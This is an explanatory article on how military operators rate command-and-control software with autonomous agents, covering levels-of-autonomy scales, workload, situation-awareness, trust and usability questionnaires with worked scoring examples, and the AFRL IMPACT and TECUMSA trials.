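# How military operators rate command-and-control software at high and low levels of autonomy

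## Command software with autonomous agents, and how operators are asked to rate it

Command and control (C2) means directing forces by following the situation, planning, assigning tasks and checking that people and machines carry them out. Militaries do much of this work through software. Some of it now contains autonomous agents, which are programs that plan, recommend, monitor or act on a task without step-by-step human instruction. Researchers call it human-autonomy teaming when people and agents share tasks toward a common goal.

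Developers of such systems usually want operators' opinions long before the software is used in war. They ask serving operators or subject-matter experts (SMEs), who are people with relevant military experience, to use the system or watch someone else use it. Participants then fill out questionnaires about how hard the work was, whether they knew what was going on, and whether the system would help in a real operation. These trials matter partly because other testing has been thin. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense (DoD), found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that autonomous functions then in the field had bypassed the formal test process under the pressure of the recent wars. It also described a lack of trust among commanders and operators that those functions would work as intended in every situation.

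### What the operator does, and what agents can take over

A C2 station for unmanned vehicles typically shows a map, a list of vehicles, video feeds and a few chat windows. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) develops these stations, and its *Project BOAR* (2024) describes a single station for controlling vehicles on land, in the air, at sea and under water. The operator assigns jobs to vehicles, plans their routes, monitors whether the plan is working and decides how to respond to events. Software can help with all of these tasks. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that allocate vehicles, plan routes and recommend courses of action in a simulation where a dozen vehicles defend a base.

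A hypothetical base-defence case illustrates the division of work. One operator has twelve vehicles on patrol at night when a sensor on the northern fence reports movement.

Suppose first that the agents are off. The operator reads the alert in a chat window, finds the stretch of fence on the map and opens the nearest fixed camera, which shows only darkness. A ground robot is close but has no thermal camera. A fixed-wing aircraft could be there in a minute but cannot hover. A quadcopter three minutes away has a thermal camera and enough battery, so she plots it a route point by point, keeping it clear of the runway, and sends it. She then moves another vehicle to cover the patrol sector it left. Throughout, she has to keep checking the quadcopter's track and battery, because nothing will warn her if it falls behind. When the video shows a person with bolt cutters, she decides to call out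 the guard force and types the message herself.

When the same alert arrives with the agents on, one agent marks the stretch of fence on the map and turns the nearest camera toward it. The operator calls a play, a high-level command, such as inspecting a location, that software turns into vehicle assignments and routes. An allocation agent compares all twelve vehicles on arrival time, sensors and fuel and proposes the quadcopter. A route planner draws a path around the runway, and another vehicle gets orders to cover the gap. The plan appears on the screen with an arrival time, and the operator has fifteen seconds to veto it before the quadcopter leaves. A monitoring agent then compares progress with the plan and flags the vehicle if it runs late. When the person with the bolt cutters appears, the software recommends calling out the guard force and drafts the message, which goes out once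 the operator approves it.

These two set-ups are low-autonomy and high-autonomy configurations of the same system, in which its agents do less or more of the deciding and acting. The high-autonomy configuration saves a great deal of clicking, but it also changes the skills the operator needs. Suppose the quadcopter's thermal lens fogged up an hour ago. An operator who has been picking vehicles by hand all night may well know that, while an operator who has been approving plans has fifteen seconds to find out. The general danger is an old concern in the field. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, a 2014 experimental paper, warns that automation can harm the performance of the whole system if it fails to reduce the operator's load or merely turns it into other, more diffuse forms.

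### Ten levels and four stages

Researchers have tried since the 1970s to put numbers on the difference between the two configurations. The best-known attempt came from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, who were writing about the remote control of undersea vehicles, their manipulators and their sensors. Their original table ran to three pages and most later authors condense it. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, give a short version of the scale, which amounts to this:

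1. The operator does everything.
2. The computer offers a set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests a single action.
5. The computer carries out that action if the operator approves.
6. The computer gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the operator.
8. The computer acts, and informs the operator only on request.
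9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether the operator hears about it.
10. The computer acts on everything and ignores the operator.

In the fence example, the software is at level 1 with the agents off. With the agents on, it is harder to place because its actions fall at three different levels within a few minutes. Sending the quadcopter is level 6, because it goes ahead unless the operator objects. Calling out the guard force is level 5, because it requires approval. Turning the camera toward the fence is about level 7.

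A second scheme deals with this by dividing the work into functions before grading how automated each one is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can be automated to any degree on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and the degree can differ between functions in a single system. In the fence example, turning the camera is information acquisition, comparing twelve vehicles on fuel and arrival time is analysis, choosing the quadcopter is decision selection, and flying it along the route is implementation.

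The split helps when interpreting trials, because two systems that look about equally autonomous can leave the operator with very different jobs. One might gather and sort all the information but leave every choice to the operator, while another might leave her to find an intruder unaided and then take over the response. Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, then by factors such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

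### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board wanted to abandon the concept of levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many DoD-funded studies of the levels and found them unhelpful to system designers, even counterproductive. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on the collaboration between computer and operator, and that they imply machine intelligence comes in discrete steps. They also suggest that a designer can set one level for a class of vehicle for an entire mission, although some functions may need a human decision while the operator has delegated others. The board thought that programmes using the levels as a development roadmap had produced machines with particular functions but little overall resilience.

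Instead of levels, it proposed examining a design by echelon, mission phase and trade-offs. Echelon matters because a vehicle operator, a section leader and a mission commander each have different work to delegate. Mission phase matters because quiet patrolling and responding to a live alarm require different divisions of labour. The trade-offs are ones that designers often make without noticing. For example, a planner tuned to give the best answer in expected situations tends to be brittle in unexpected ones, and a very efficient planner can lock its users into a wrong plan.

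Part of this objection applies only to the single ten-level scale. Twelve years earlier, the four-stage model had already allowed a system to be at several levels at once. But other evidence suggests that autonomy is hard to score by any method. Atyabi and colleagues imagined three underwater vehicles making the same trip, one fully autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one driven by a person, and scored them on three published autonomy scales other than Sheridan's. None of the scales separated the three vehicles properly. One gave all three the same result because it counted what a vehicle could do, regardless of whether the ability came from the vehicle or the person steering it.

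A more damaging criticism is that the level of automation may not predict performance, workload or awareness in complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning made this criticism in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber, an engineering professor who had defended the levels while conceding that results were inconsistent. They re-examined the main meta-analysis of the subject, which pooled 18 studies. Only four had used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military participants a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little sign in those four studies that the level of automation predicts these outcomes. They also cited airlines that had written rigid automation levels into their policies and later gave them up, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other systems in ways that no single scale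 describes. The reliance on students is a serious problem for anyone interested in trained military operators, and it is a reason to run trials with real operators even when only a few are available.

*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) reports defenses of the levels by Kaber and by Mica Endsley, who has studied automation and awareness since the 1990s. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that a level can change during a mission, that designers must decide these matters anyway, and that levels give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects people. The Academies' committee treats the criticisms as refuted. That seems too generous on prediction, since none of the four points supplies the missing data from skilled operators. The last point is hard to dispute, however, because an experimenter who wants to know whether operators do better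 with more autonomy needs at least two conditions and a written account of how they differ. Endsley and Kaber did this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used different divisions of control between person and computer as the experimental conditions in a dynamic control task.

Military designers still use levels of autonomy. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, starts with an eight-level NASA scheme and names the levels. The team built two interfaces for supervising uncrewed boats. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the human selects among them. At level 6, "goal delegation", the human sets goals, the software generates and executes tasks, and the human can step in only after execution has begun. Two experts in naval operations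 judged both interfaces in a scenario whose time pressure rose in three steps, from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear preference, as each level had strengths in different situations. The designers then built a mixed version, in which the software gathers and interprets information at level 6 but needs human approval for safety-critical or escalatory acts. Two other experts evaluated the mixed version, and their preferences also varied with the situation and the step of the decision. Four people are too few to settle much, but their responses fit the board's view that one level does not suit a whole mission.

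Level numbers alone can mislead, because different scales give the same behaviour different numbers. At level 4 on the Dutch scale, the software goes ahead with its own proposal if the human selects nothing within a set time. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale that is level 6. The Dutch level 6, where the software acts and the human may override it afterwards, is close to their level 7. Readers therefore learn very little from a trial report that gives only "level 4 against level 6". A useful description lists what the agents may do at each stage, what needs approval, how long the operator has to object, and who can change the setting mid-mission. The National Academies call automation adaptable when the operator sets the level and adaptive when the system does. Operators who can lower an agent's autonomy are rating something different from operators who can't.

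### Who operates and who watches

Trials differ as much in who operates the software as in what it does. In the format that needs the least training, an expert operator, often someone from the development team, runs a scenario while subject-matter experts watch and ask questions. Learning to use a station that controls a dozen vehicles can take days, which few senior officers can spare, but an experienced officer can watch for an hour and form a view on whether the system would fit the way a unit works. Observers cannot judge how the work feels, and a practised demonstrator makes any interface look easy, so their ratings of usability or workload are guesses.

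In the second format, the SMEs operate the station themselves after some hours of instruction. Their workload ratings then describe work they did, and the software can log what they clicked and when. But the ratings reflect the SMEs' inexperience with the system as well as its quality. An agent that seems indispensable to a novice may matter less to someone with a month of practice. A novice may also undervalue a complicated agent because they don't yet understand what it is for.

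Neither format includes a comparison unless the organisers add one. A comparator is the condition against which people judge a system, such as the same station with its agents switched off. Without one, participants supply their own. One might compare the new station with what he used on his last deployment, and another with what she expected from the briefing, so a score of 4 out of 5 would mean something different from each of them. Several of the best-known trials in this field had no low-autonomy condition, so their scores apply to the whole station and the agents' contribution can't be separated out.

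The third format is the within-subject comparison, in which each participant tries every configuration. Participants differ in how generously they rate, but this affects both of a person's scores, so the difference between the two is more informative than either score alone. People improve with practice, so half of them should start with the agents on and half with the agents off. The scenarios must be equally hard but not identical, or participants will know on the second run where the intruder is. Participants can also see which configuration has the new technology, and varying the order doesn't hide this. Some experimenters instead give each configuration to a different group, which avoids practice effects but needs many more people.

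Sometimes operators have no working system to try. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, were developing measures for crews of future US Army combat vehicles that would command robotic ones. No such vehicle or experienced crew was available, so they interviewed two majors about how armoured platoons communicate now. This is a sensible way to begin a design, but it produces expert opinion about a concept, not a rating of a working system.

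### The instruments

Some instruments record what participants think, and others record what they do or know. The results can differ because an operator can feel in command while missing much of what is happening.

**Workload.** NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is the usual measure of workload, the demand that a task makes on a person. After a run the participant marks six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so that a high mark is bad on all six. In the full version the participant also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the score is

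TLX = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15.

Many trials skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average, known as raw TLX. Suppose the operator at the fence marks mental demand 70, physical demand 10, time pressure 80, performance 30, effort 60 and frustration 40. The plain average is 290 ÷ 6, or about 48. If her weights, in the same order, are 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1, the weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Both scores record her opinion of the same quarter of an hour, yet they differ by about 16 points, so it makes no sense to compare one trial's raw scores with another's weighted ones.

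**Situation awareness.** This means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Its two standard instruments are opposites. SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks participants to rate themselves, usually on ten seven-point scales. Three concern the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was), four the attention the person could supply, and three how well he or she understood it. Adding up each group gives D, S and U, and

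SART = U − (D − S),

which can run from −14 to 46. Take an operator with U = 15, D = 15 and S = 18, for a score of 18. Switch the agents on, let them smooth out the situation so that D falls to 9, and the score climbs to 24 although her understanding has not improved at all. SART therefore has a built-in tendency to reward configurations that make the work feel lighter. It records opinion, and it has a further weakness that all self-ratings of awareness share: people do not know what they have failed to notice.

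Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests operators instead of asking their opinion. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Where is the quadcopter?", "Which part of the fence has no cover?" and "Which vehicle will run out of fuel first?" These test perceiving, understanding and projecting ahead, in that order, and the experimenter marks the answers against the true state of the simulation. Test performance is much closer to behaviour than opinion is, though an operator can know the right answer and not act on it. SAGAT needs a simulator that can be paused, which rules out most live exercises, and the pauses interrupt the work.

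What a trial finds can depend on what it measures. The National Academies cite an experiment in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time spent under automation mainly affected workload. A trial that used only NASA-TLX, which measures workload, could miss the effect on situation awareness.

**Trust.** Operators rate their trust in a system by marking how far they agree with statements about it. A widely used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements on seven-point scales. Five of them express suspicion, and researchers usually reverse those scores before averaging. The result measures opinion, and a high score is not automatically good. Designers want calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is, and the questionnaire doesn't measure reliability. To assess calibration, the trial needs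 a log of which recommendations were right and which ones the operator accepted. If an agent makes 20 recommendations and 18 are right, an operator who accepts all 20 has relied on it too much, regardless of her questionnaire answers. One who accepts the 18 and rejects the other two has relied on it about the right amount. This test measures behaviour, but it works only if the scenario contains some bad recommendations.

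**Military utility** ratings record how valuable SMEs think the system, or one of its functions, would be in real operations, typically on a five-point or seven-point scale. Each trial team writes its own questions, so the same score can mean different things in different trials. Perceived usefulness is a closely related measure of whether a participant thinks the system would help with the job. Both are opinions and forecasts, since the rater is imagining an operation that has not taken place. Experts are still worth asking because they will notice problems that no workload scale would reveal, such as a plan that breaks the rules of engagement or needs radio bandwidth that no unit has. Their written comments are often more useful than the score.

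With a **forced-preference** question, experimenters ask participants which of the configurations they have just compared they would rather have, and allow no ties. The answer is an opinion, but it is at least clear what the preferred configuration was compared with. The answer records only the choice, so a participant who can barely tell two configurations apart counts as much as one who strongly disliked the second. A single overall question would also have hidden the Dutch naval experts' view that their preference depended on the situation. When participants can switch agents on and off during a mission, their choices also show what they prefer, probably better than their answers to a question would.

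**Usability.** The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, has ten statements, and the participant answers each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the two sets need opposite treatment. Writing x for an answer,

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (x − 1) over odd items + sum of (5 − x) over even items].

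Each item contributes between 0 and 4 points, the ten together between 0 and 40, and the factor of 2.5 stretches the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Here is an invented answer sheet from one operator after the agents-on run at the fence, with the statements in paraphrase:

| Item | Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
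| 3 | Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Would need technical support | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Functions well integrated | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Had to learn a lot first | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 30, so the score is 2.5 × 30 = 75, which is not a percentage. Usability practitioners commonly take 68 as the average score across products, so this station would be a little above average. A change of one step on one item moves a person's score by 2.5 points, and with only a few raters such changes do not always average out. SUS records opinion and has no items about agents. A station with clear menus could score well despite a poor route planner, and a low score might reflect only small type.

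### Measures of the team

All of these instruments measure one person at a time, which worries people who write test methods. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that a machine becomes a teammate only when it pursues the same goal as the human, itself affects the situation and coordinates its actions with the human's. Testers can then no longer predict how the pair will perform by measuring the operator and the machine separately. Mission outcomes are not enough either, because the guard force may catch the intruder even though the operator and agent misunderstood each other throughout, and the same misunderstanding may make the next mission fail.

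The framework from Wojton and colleagues sorts measures into capability, interaction and performance. Capability is what the human-machine team brings to the test, such as training, sensors and knowledge of the mission. Interaction is how its members work together during the test, and performance is the result. Each heading applies to the human, the machine and the team as a whole, which makes nine categories. The team categories include measures such as role clarity, the accuracy of shared information, the transfer of workload between members, and timeliness. Wojton and colleagues want the measures to be relevant to the mission, quantitative and, if possible, objective.

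The framework puts workload, situation awareness, trust and usability in one of its nine boxes, the one for the human during interaction. The usual instruments (NASA-TLX, SART, SAGAT, trust scales and SUS) therefore all fall in that box. A military-utility rating addresses performance, but as an expert's forecast of it. The other boxes require logs, recorded communications and knowledge of what the machine was computing, which a panel of raters with questionnaires does not provide.

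Huang and colleagues went further and proposed measuring a team's awareness, trust, workload and resilience from its interactions, such as who talks to whom, how often, and how the pattern changes when something goes wrong. This method records behaviour, and nobody has to stop work to fill in a form. The proposals came with mock data and hypothetical logs, and still needed testing on working teams of people and machines.

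## IMPACT and TECUMSA: one operator directing many vehicles

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) is a prototype station that AFRL and partners from other US services built so that one person could direct many vehicles at once. A UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any kind. The vehicles are all simulated. In the fuller version, twelve of them defend a military base, four each in the air, on the ground and on the water. AFRL tested the station with experienced military operators twice, and its successor, Allied IMPACT, was part of a multinational exercise in 2018.

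The one operator at the station decides where the vehicles go and what they do there, but does not have to interpret their video. In the experiments, the research team played the part of a sensor operator elsewhere, who interpreted the video and reported by chat or radio. A unit using IMPACT this way would need at least two people for its twelve vehicles, and the ratings come only from the one who assigned the tasks.

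### From a chat message to a moving vehicle

The station has four screens. The upper one always shows the current state of the base on a map. The operator works out new orders on a touch-sensitive screen below it, so a half-finished plan never covers the live picture. The left screen shows reference material, and the right screen shows video from the vehicles.

Suppose the commander sends a chat message about an unidentified boat near the shore. The operator right-clicks that spot on the lower map, and a ring of icons opens, showing only the plays that make sense there. She picks air surveillance. Agents use her choice and the location to pick an aircraft and plan its route, much as in the fence example, but also allow for environmental conditions and no-fly zones. The route appears on the map as a dashed line.

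So far this is only a proposal, and the operator may have information that the software lacks. If haze is coming in off the water, she can require a different sensor, which may mean a different aircraft. She can also change what the planner optimises for, and the software will produce a new plan within her constraints. She can ask aloud about alternatives, such as which vehicle would get there soonest, and the software answers in speech and text. When she is satisfied, she clicks a check mark and the dashed line becomes solid.

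Monitoring software then warns her of any delay, and she can edit the play while it is running, for example by changing the aircraft's circling pattern to a figure of eight. She can also steer a vehicle by keyboard and mouse instead of using a play, and its route then turns dark grey.

Most of IMPACT is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the software acts once the operator approves. Manual steering is level 1. The operator chooses between the two for each vehicle and each task, which makes IMPACT adaptable as the National Academies define the term. The scale has no level for the cases in between, where the operator supplies one or two constraints and the agents do the rest, though the operator's experience probably matters most in those cases.

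### The two experiments

AFRL's first experiment tested the early design, mainly to find out what to improve. Seven volunteers from an Air Force base took part. Three had flown both crewed aircraft and uncrewed ones such as the Predator and Global Hawk, and four were serving security forces members who had defended bases on deployment. One ran out of time, leaving six. They learned the system in about an hour, then worked through one scenario that opened with an aircraft investigating a suspicious boat. Each operator called about five plays, filled in questionnaires and gave an interview.

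The second experiment was much larger than the first, except in its number of participants. Its eight volunteers all had military experience, and four were still serving. Six had piloted uncrewed aircraft, one had been a sensor operator on the Predator and Reaper, and one was an expert in base defence. Their average age was 43.6.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the analysis | 6 | 8 |
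| Vehicles | 6 | 12 |
| Plays available | 13 | 25 |
| Training | about an hour | a full day, plus a refresher |
| Test | one 20-minute run | four 60-minute runs |
| Comparator | none | a station without plays |
| Words the speech system knew | 84 | 322 |

The first experiment had no baseline for comparison, so the pilots could compare IMPACT with the ground stations they had flown from, while the security personnel could compare it with a radio and a dispatcher. The team did not analyse the two groups separately because each was so small, so a favourable comment from this experiment could be based on either comparison.

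Behymer (2017), in *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles*, reported the second experiment, a within-subject comparison of IMPACT with a baseline station. Participants did a simpler mission and a more complex one on each station, with complexity determined by the number and timing of the tasks. They finished both runs on one station before moving to the other, and the team varied which station came first.

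Besides reacting to alarms, operators had standing duties, such as getting pictures of all four sides of a building at set intervals or keeping an aircraft ahead of a ground vehicle as its scout. The commander also sent them questions by chat, such as how long it would take to stage a show of force at one of the gates. In a combined sixteen hours on IMPACT, the eight operators called 388 plays, or roughly one every two and a half minutes per operator.

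Participants performed better with IMPACT than with the baseline on several measures of mission performance, rated it more usable and preferred it. They also needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a play. The reduction in clicks is the least surprising result, since a play is designed to replace a string of separate commands with one. It confirms that the software works as intended, but the other performance measures matter more because fewer clicks don't in themselves make a base safer.

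Clicks are also a poor measure of workload. An operator who approves an agent's plan clicks once but may have spent half a minute checking whether the agent picked a sensible vehicle. Someone who plots a route by hand clicks many times with little thought. The warning that automation can make work less visible applies to play-calling, which replaces manual effort with checking.

In their summary of the project, Draper and colleagues concluded that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. The experiment supports this conclusion if "effective" means better than the baseline station after a day of training.

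### What the baseline lacked

The baseline station represented the state of the art at the time and had no play-based interface or speech control. Comparing the new station with it was useful for deciding whether to replace existing stations, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of autonomy, because the two stations differed in their interface as well as in how much the software decided.

Suppose an operator got an aircraft to the boat a minute sooner with IMPACT. The allocation agent might have chosen a faster aircraft than she would have, the ring of icons might have saved her from searching through menus, or the map symbols might have made it obvious which aircraft was free. Only the first is a benefit of giving the software more of the decision. The other two would help just as much if the operator chose every vehicle herself.

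Behymer presented the experiment as a test of interfaces. In the dissertation, Behymer criticises developers of automated support for too often trying to replace the human decision maker, and proposes ecological interface design as a remedy. This approach aims to show the possibilities and limits of the work on the screen, so that operators don't have to work them out. Behymer wanted the displays to support skill-based behaviour (practised actions, such as selecting a vehicle on a map), rule-based behaviour (following a known procedure, such as the checklist for a suspicious boat) and knowledge-based behaviour (reasoning through a situation that no procedure covers), and concluded from the results that ecological design can support all three.

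That conclusion has the same problem as a conclusion about autonomy. IMPACT had both ecological displays and capable agents, while the baseline lacked the whole play-based package, so comparing the two systems cannot show how much the displays and the agents each contributed. It would have helped to add a third condition with IMPACT's maps, icons and task list, but with the operator choosing each vehicle and drawing each route. Any difference between that condition and the full IMPACT would then be due to the agents, and any difference between it and the baseline would be due to the interface. Each participant would have needed another two hours of trials and more training.

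The preference result is a little weaker still because participants knew which station was new, and Behymer belonged to the team that developed it. People often rate a system more generously when its designers are present. However, six of the eight had flown uncrewed aircraft from conventional stations, and any habits they brought should have favoured the baseline. They still performed better with IMPACT after so little practice, which is fairly good evidence for the package as a whole.

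### Speech, touch and mouse

The two experiments also showed how operators gave commands when they could choose the method. In earlier trials of play-calling with three uncrewed aircraft, participants had said they would like to switch between speech, touch and mouse partway through a single call, so the IMPACT team let operators use any of the three for every step of a play.

Operators rarely used speech or touch. In the first experiment, two operators tried speech but always clicked the mouse to confirm, and one tried touch but never completed a play that way. In the second experiment, operators made three of their 388 calls by speech and none by touch.

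The comments alone would have given a different impression, because several participants in the first experiment spoke well of speech, especially the security personnel, who found the commands very similar to the dispatch calls they made on duty. Others said they would have used touch more if the screen had worked better. These may have been sincere opinions about an ideal version of each method, but the versions they used were unreliable. The speech system got about 22% of words wrong in the first experiment, even when operators used phrases it was built to recognise. For the second experiment, the team gave it a much larger vocabulary and a new acoustic model, but the error rate was still about 23%, or 34% including phrases outside its grammar.

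The area of a play icon that responded to touch was about 6 mm across in the first experiment and 8 mm in the second, while the US military's design standard recommends 15 mm. The second experiment also used a larger screen, so participants had to reach farther. Half of the participants reported difficulty with touch, so the results are weak evidence of how operators would use a well-made touchscreen.

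Two operators in the second experiment called a play aloud but didn't confirm it straight away. The plan stayed open on the screen while they called other plays, and the average time to finish a spoken call rose to 14 minutes. This is a weakness of level 5 automation, which does nothing until someone approves. At level 6 the vehicle would have left after a short delay, which would have been better if the plan was sound but worse if the speech system had got the location wrong.

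Operators chose speech for one task, answering the commander's questions. They usually got the information they needed by asking the software aloud, despite the recognition errors, and several said this was useful. For calling plays, the mouse was quick and always worked. It is reasonable to tolerate more recognition errors in questions than in orders, because a misheard order can send a vehicle to the wrong place, while a misheard question wastes a few seconds.

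The ratings were far less informative than the record of what people clicked and said. In the second experiment, participants rated touch and speech on ease of use, ease of learning and potential value, but the questionnaire had no item for the mouse. The team had to use the rating of the play-calling panel instead, which might have reflected the layout of the icons as much as the mouse.

### The Task Manager

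A play directs the vehicles, but the operator also has to remember why she called it and which other tasks are outstanding. IMPACT has a Task Manager for this. In the second experiment, a message about an unidentified boat would appear there as a heading, with the steps of the standard response listed under it. Clicking a step brought up either more detailed instructions or a button that opened the right play.

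The eight operators differed in how they called plays. Three used the Task Manager, and for two of them it was the main method. Three others mostly used a separate panel of play icons. The ring of icons on the map was the most popular method overall, and seven operators used it at least once. A designer who looked only at the totals might have removed the Task Manager's play buttons, which two operators relied on most.

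The team described a later version in *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019). In this version, an intelligent agent turns events reported in chat into task icons. The operator and her teammates can see each task's priority, how recent it is and whether it is finished.

Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, reported how people rated this tool in an experiment on team structure. Each of the 24 participants shared the defence of a base with a teammate, who was human for half of them and autonomous for the other half. They rated the Task Manager on five-point scales, with no other version to compare it with:

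| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The overall look and feel was effective | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| The icons were intuitive | 4.04 | 0.81 |
| Tasks had appropriate priorities | 4.46 | 0.66 |
| It was clear which steps to take | 4.42 | 0.65 |

These are high scores, and the first varied little between people. If all 24 people answered in whole points, the only combination that gives that mean and standard deviation is fifteen 4s and nine 5s, so nobody was neutral or negative about the overall look and feel.

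The same people also found problems with the tool that prompted a redesign. They had to open a pop-up window to see a task's progress, and they found it hard to tell which play belonged to which task. They also had to inspect the circle around each icon to see who was responsible for what. The circle was solid for their own tasks, dotted for a teammate's and a mixture of the two for shared ones.

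In the new design, a bar under each icon fills as subtasks are completed. Each task has its own colour, and plays called in response to it use the same one. Tasks are arranged in columns by who has them, so users can see at a glance how the work is divided. Participants disagreed about whether teammates' tasks should appear on the main display, but all wanted to be able to find that information. The designers hid teammates' columns by default and added a button to show them.

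Users rated the Task Manager as good overall, but in their comments they described particular moments when it slowed them down. Someone can sincerely give a display 4 out of 5 and still waste several seconds on it every time a task changes hands. A military customer who saw only the four average ratings might reasonably have decided that the Task Manager needed no more work.

### TECUMSA and the air mission commander

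TECUMSA (Tasking and Execution of Collaborative Unmanned and Manned Systems with Autonomy) applies similar ideas to air missions. Its user is an air mission commander, the officer in charge of the aircraft in an operation such as an air assault, in which helicopters carry troops to their objective. The commander directs crewed and uncrewed aircraft together over territory where an enemy can shoot at them. Agents plan routes and allocate tasks among the aircraft to help the commander carry out reconnaissance and surveillance and deal with threats.

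The developers spent three years designing, testing and revising the suite. During that time, a total of 15 Army aviators flew several hours of simulated air assaults in two formal evaluations. Like the pilots and base-defence personnel for IMPACT, they were close to the intended users. The central question was which control mechanisms would let a commander control the operation stably and reliably, given the limits of one person's attention.

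The developers used plays to delegate continuous manual control, the moment-to-moment work of controlling an aircraft, to automation. The commander keeps supervisory control and decides how much authority to hand over. The work led to two design principles, observability and directability. Observability means that the commander can see and understand what is happening, including what the agents are doing, in relation to her own goals. Directability means that she can change what the agents do.

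A commander needs both an informative display and quick controls. In a hypothetical mission, two uncrewed aircraft are searching a valley for missile launchers ten minutes ahead of the troop helicopters. One turns back with a fault, and the allocation agent extends the other's route to cover the gap, which leaves the coverage too thin to be safe. If the display shows only that the search is under way, the commander has no reason to intervene, however good her controls are. If it shows the thin coverage but redirecting an aircraft takes six menu steps, she may not be able to fix the problem in time.

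Standard questionnaires cover these two principles unevenly. Observability overlaps with situation awareness, which SART and SAGAT measure. Neither NASA-TLX nor SUS has an item on whether an operator could redirect an agent when it mattered. An evaluator has to find that out by building a bad plan into the scenario and recording how long the operator takes to correct it, or by watching closely and asking afterwards.

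TECUMSA therefore contributes mostly to design. Watching fifteen aviators work with a developing system over three years can reveal a great deal about which features help a commander understand and redirect her aircraft. These observations don't show how much better or worse the aviators would have done with less autonomy, which would require running the same missions with the suite's planning and allocation agents switched off.

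### One evaluation or several

Behymer's experiment and TECUMSA's three-year cycle served different purposes. A single controlled evaluation keeps the design fixed and compares it with an alternative. It can show that one station outperformed another for the participants and missions tested, but not whether the participants' complaints were easy to fix or whether they would have liked the system as much after a month.

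Repeated evaluation can show whether fixes work, as it did with IMPACT's input methods. After the first experiment, it was reasonable to think that bigger icons and a larger vocabulary would persuade operators to accept touch and speech. The second experiment showed that the team's changes had not done so. With only the first experiment, the team could have reported that operators liked the idea of all three methods and that it was addressing the faults.

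Usability ratings from the two IMPACT experiments are hard to compare because the second experiment had twice as many vehicles, runs three times as long, a day of training instead of an hour, and different participants. If the average rating had risen by half a point, it would have been unclear whether the new design, the extra training or a more generous panel was responsible. Developers who want to measure progress need to hold something constant, such as one scenario that every panel works through in every round.

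Bringing back the same experts for each round also keeps the raters constant, which removes differences in how generously people rate. First-time users of a complicated system spend much of their effort finding the right button, but by the third round an expert can judge whether the allocation agent makes sound choices, which is closer to what a military customer needs to know.

Returning experts bring biases, however. They have learned to work around the system's oddities and stop noticing them, so their usability ratings rise even if the interface stays the same. They may have suggested some of the changes, and they get to know the developers, both of which make it harder to be critical. Their point of comparison also shifts, usually without anyone recording it. In the first round they compare the prototype with the station they use at work, but by the third they compare it with last year's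 prototype, which had more faults.

The average rating can also rise because the panel has changed. Suppose eight experts rate a prototype 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 3.5. If the two who gave it a 2 are too busy to return for the next evaluation and the other six repeat their scores, the average rises to 4.0, even though neither the software nor anyone's opinion has changed.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. Developers can mix newcomers with returning experts and report the two groups' scores separately. They can publish how many people declined to come back, and compare only the scores of those who attended both rounds. Best of all, they can keep the old version running and compare each participant's scores for the old and new versions in every round.

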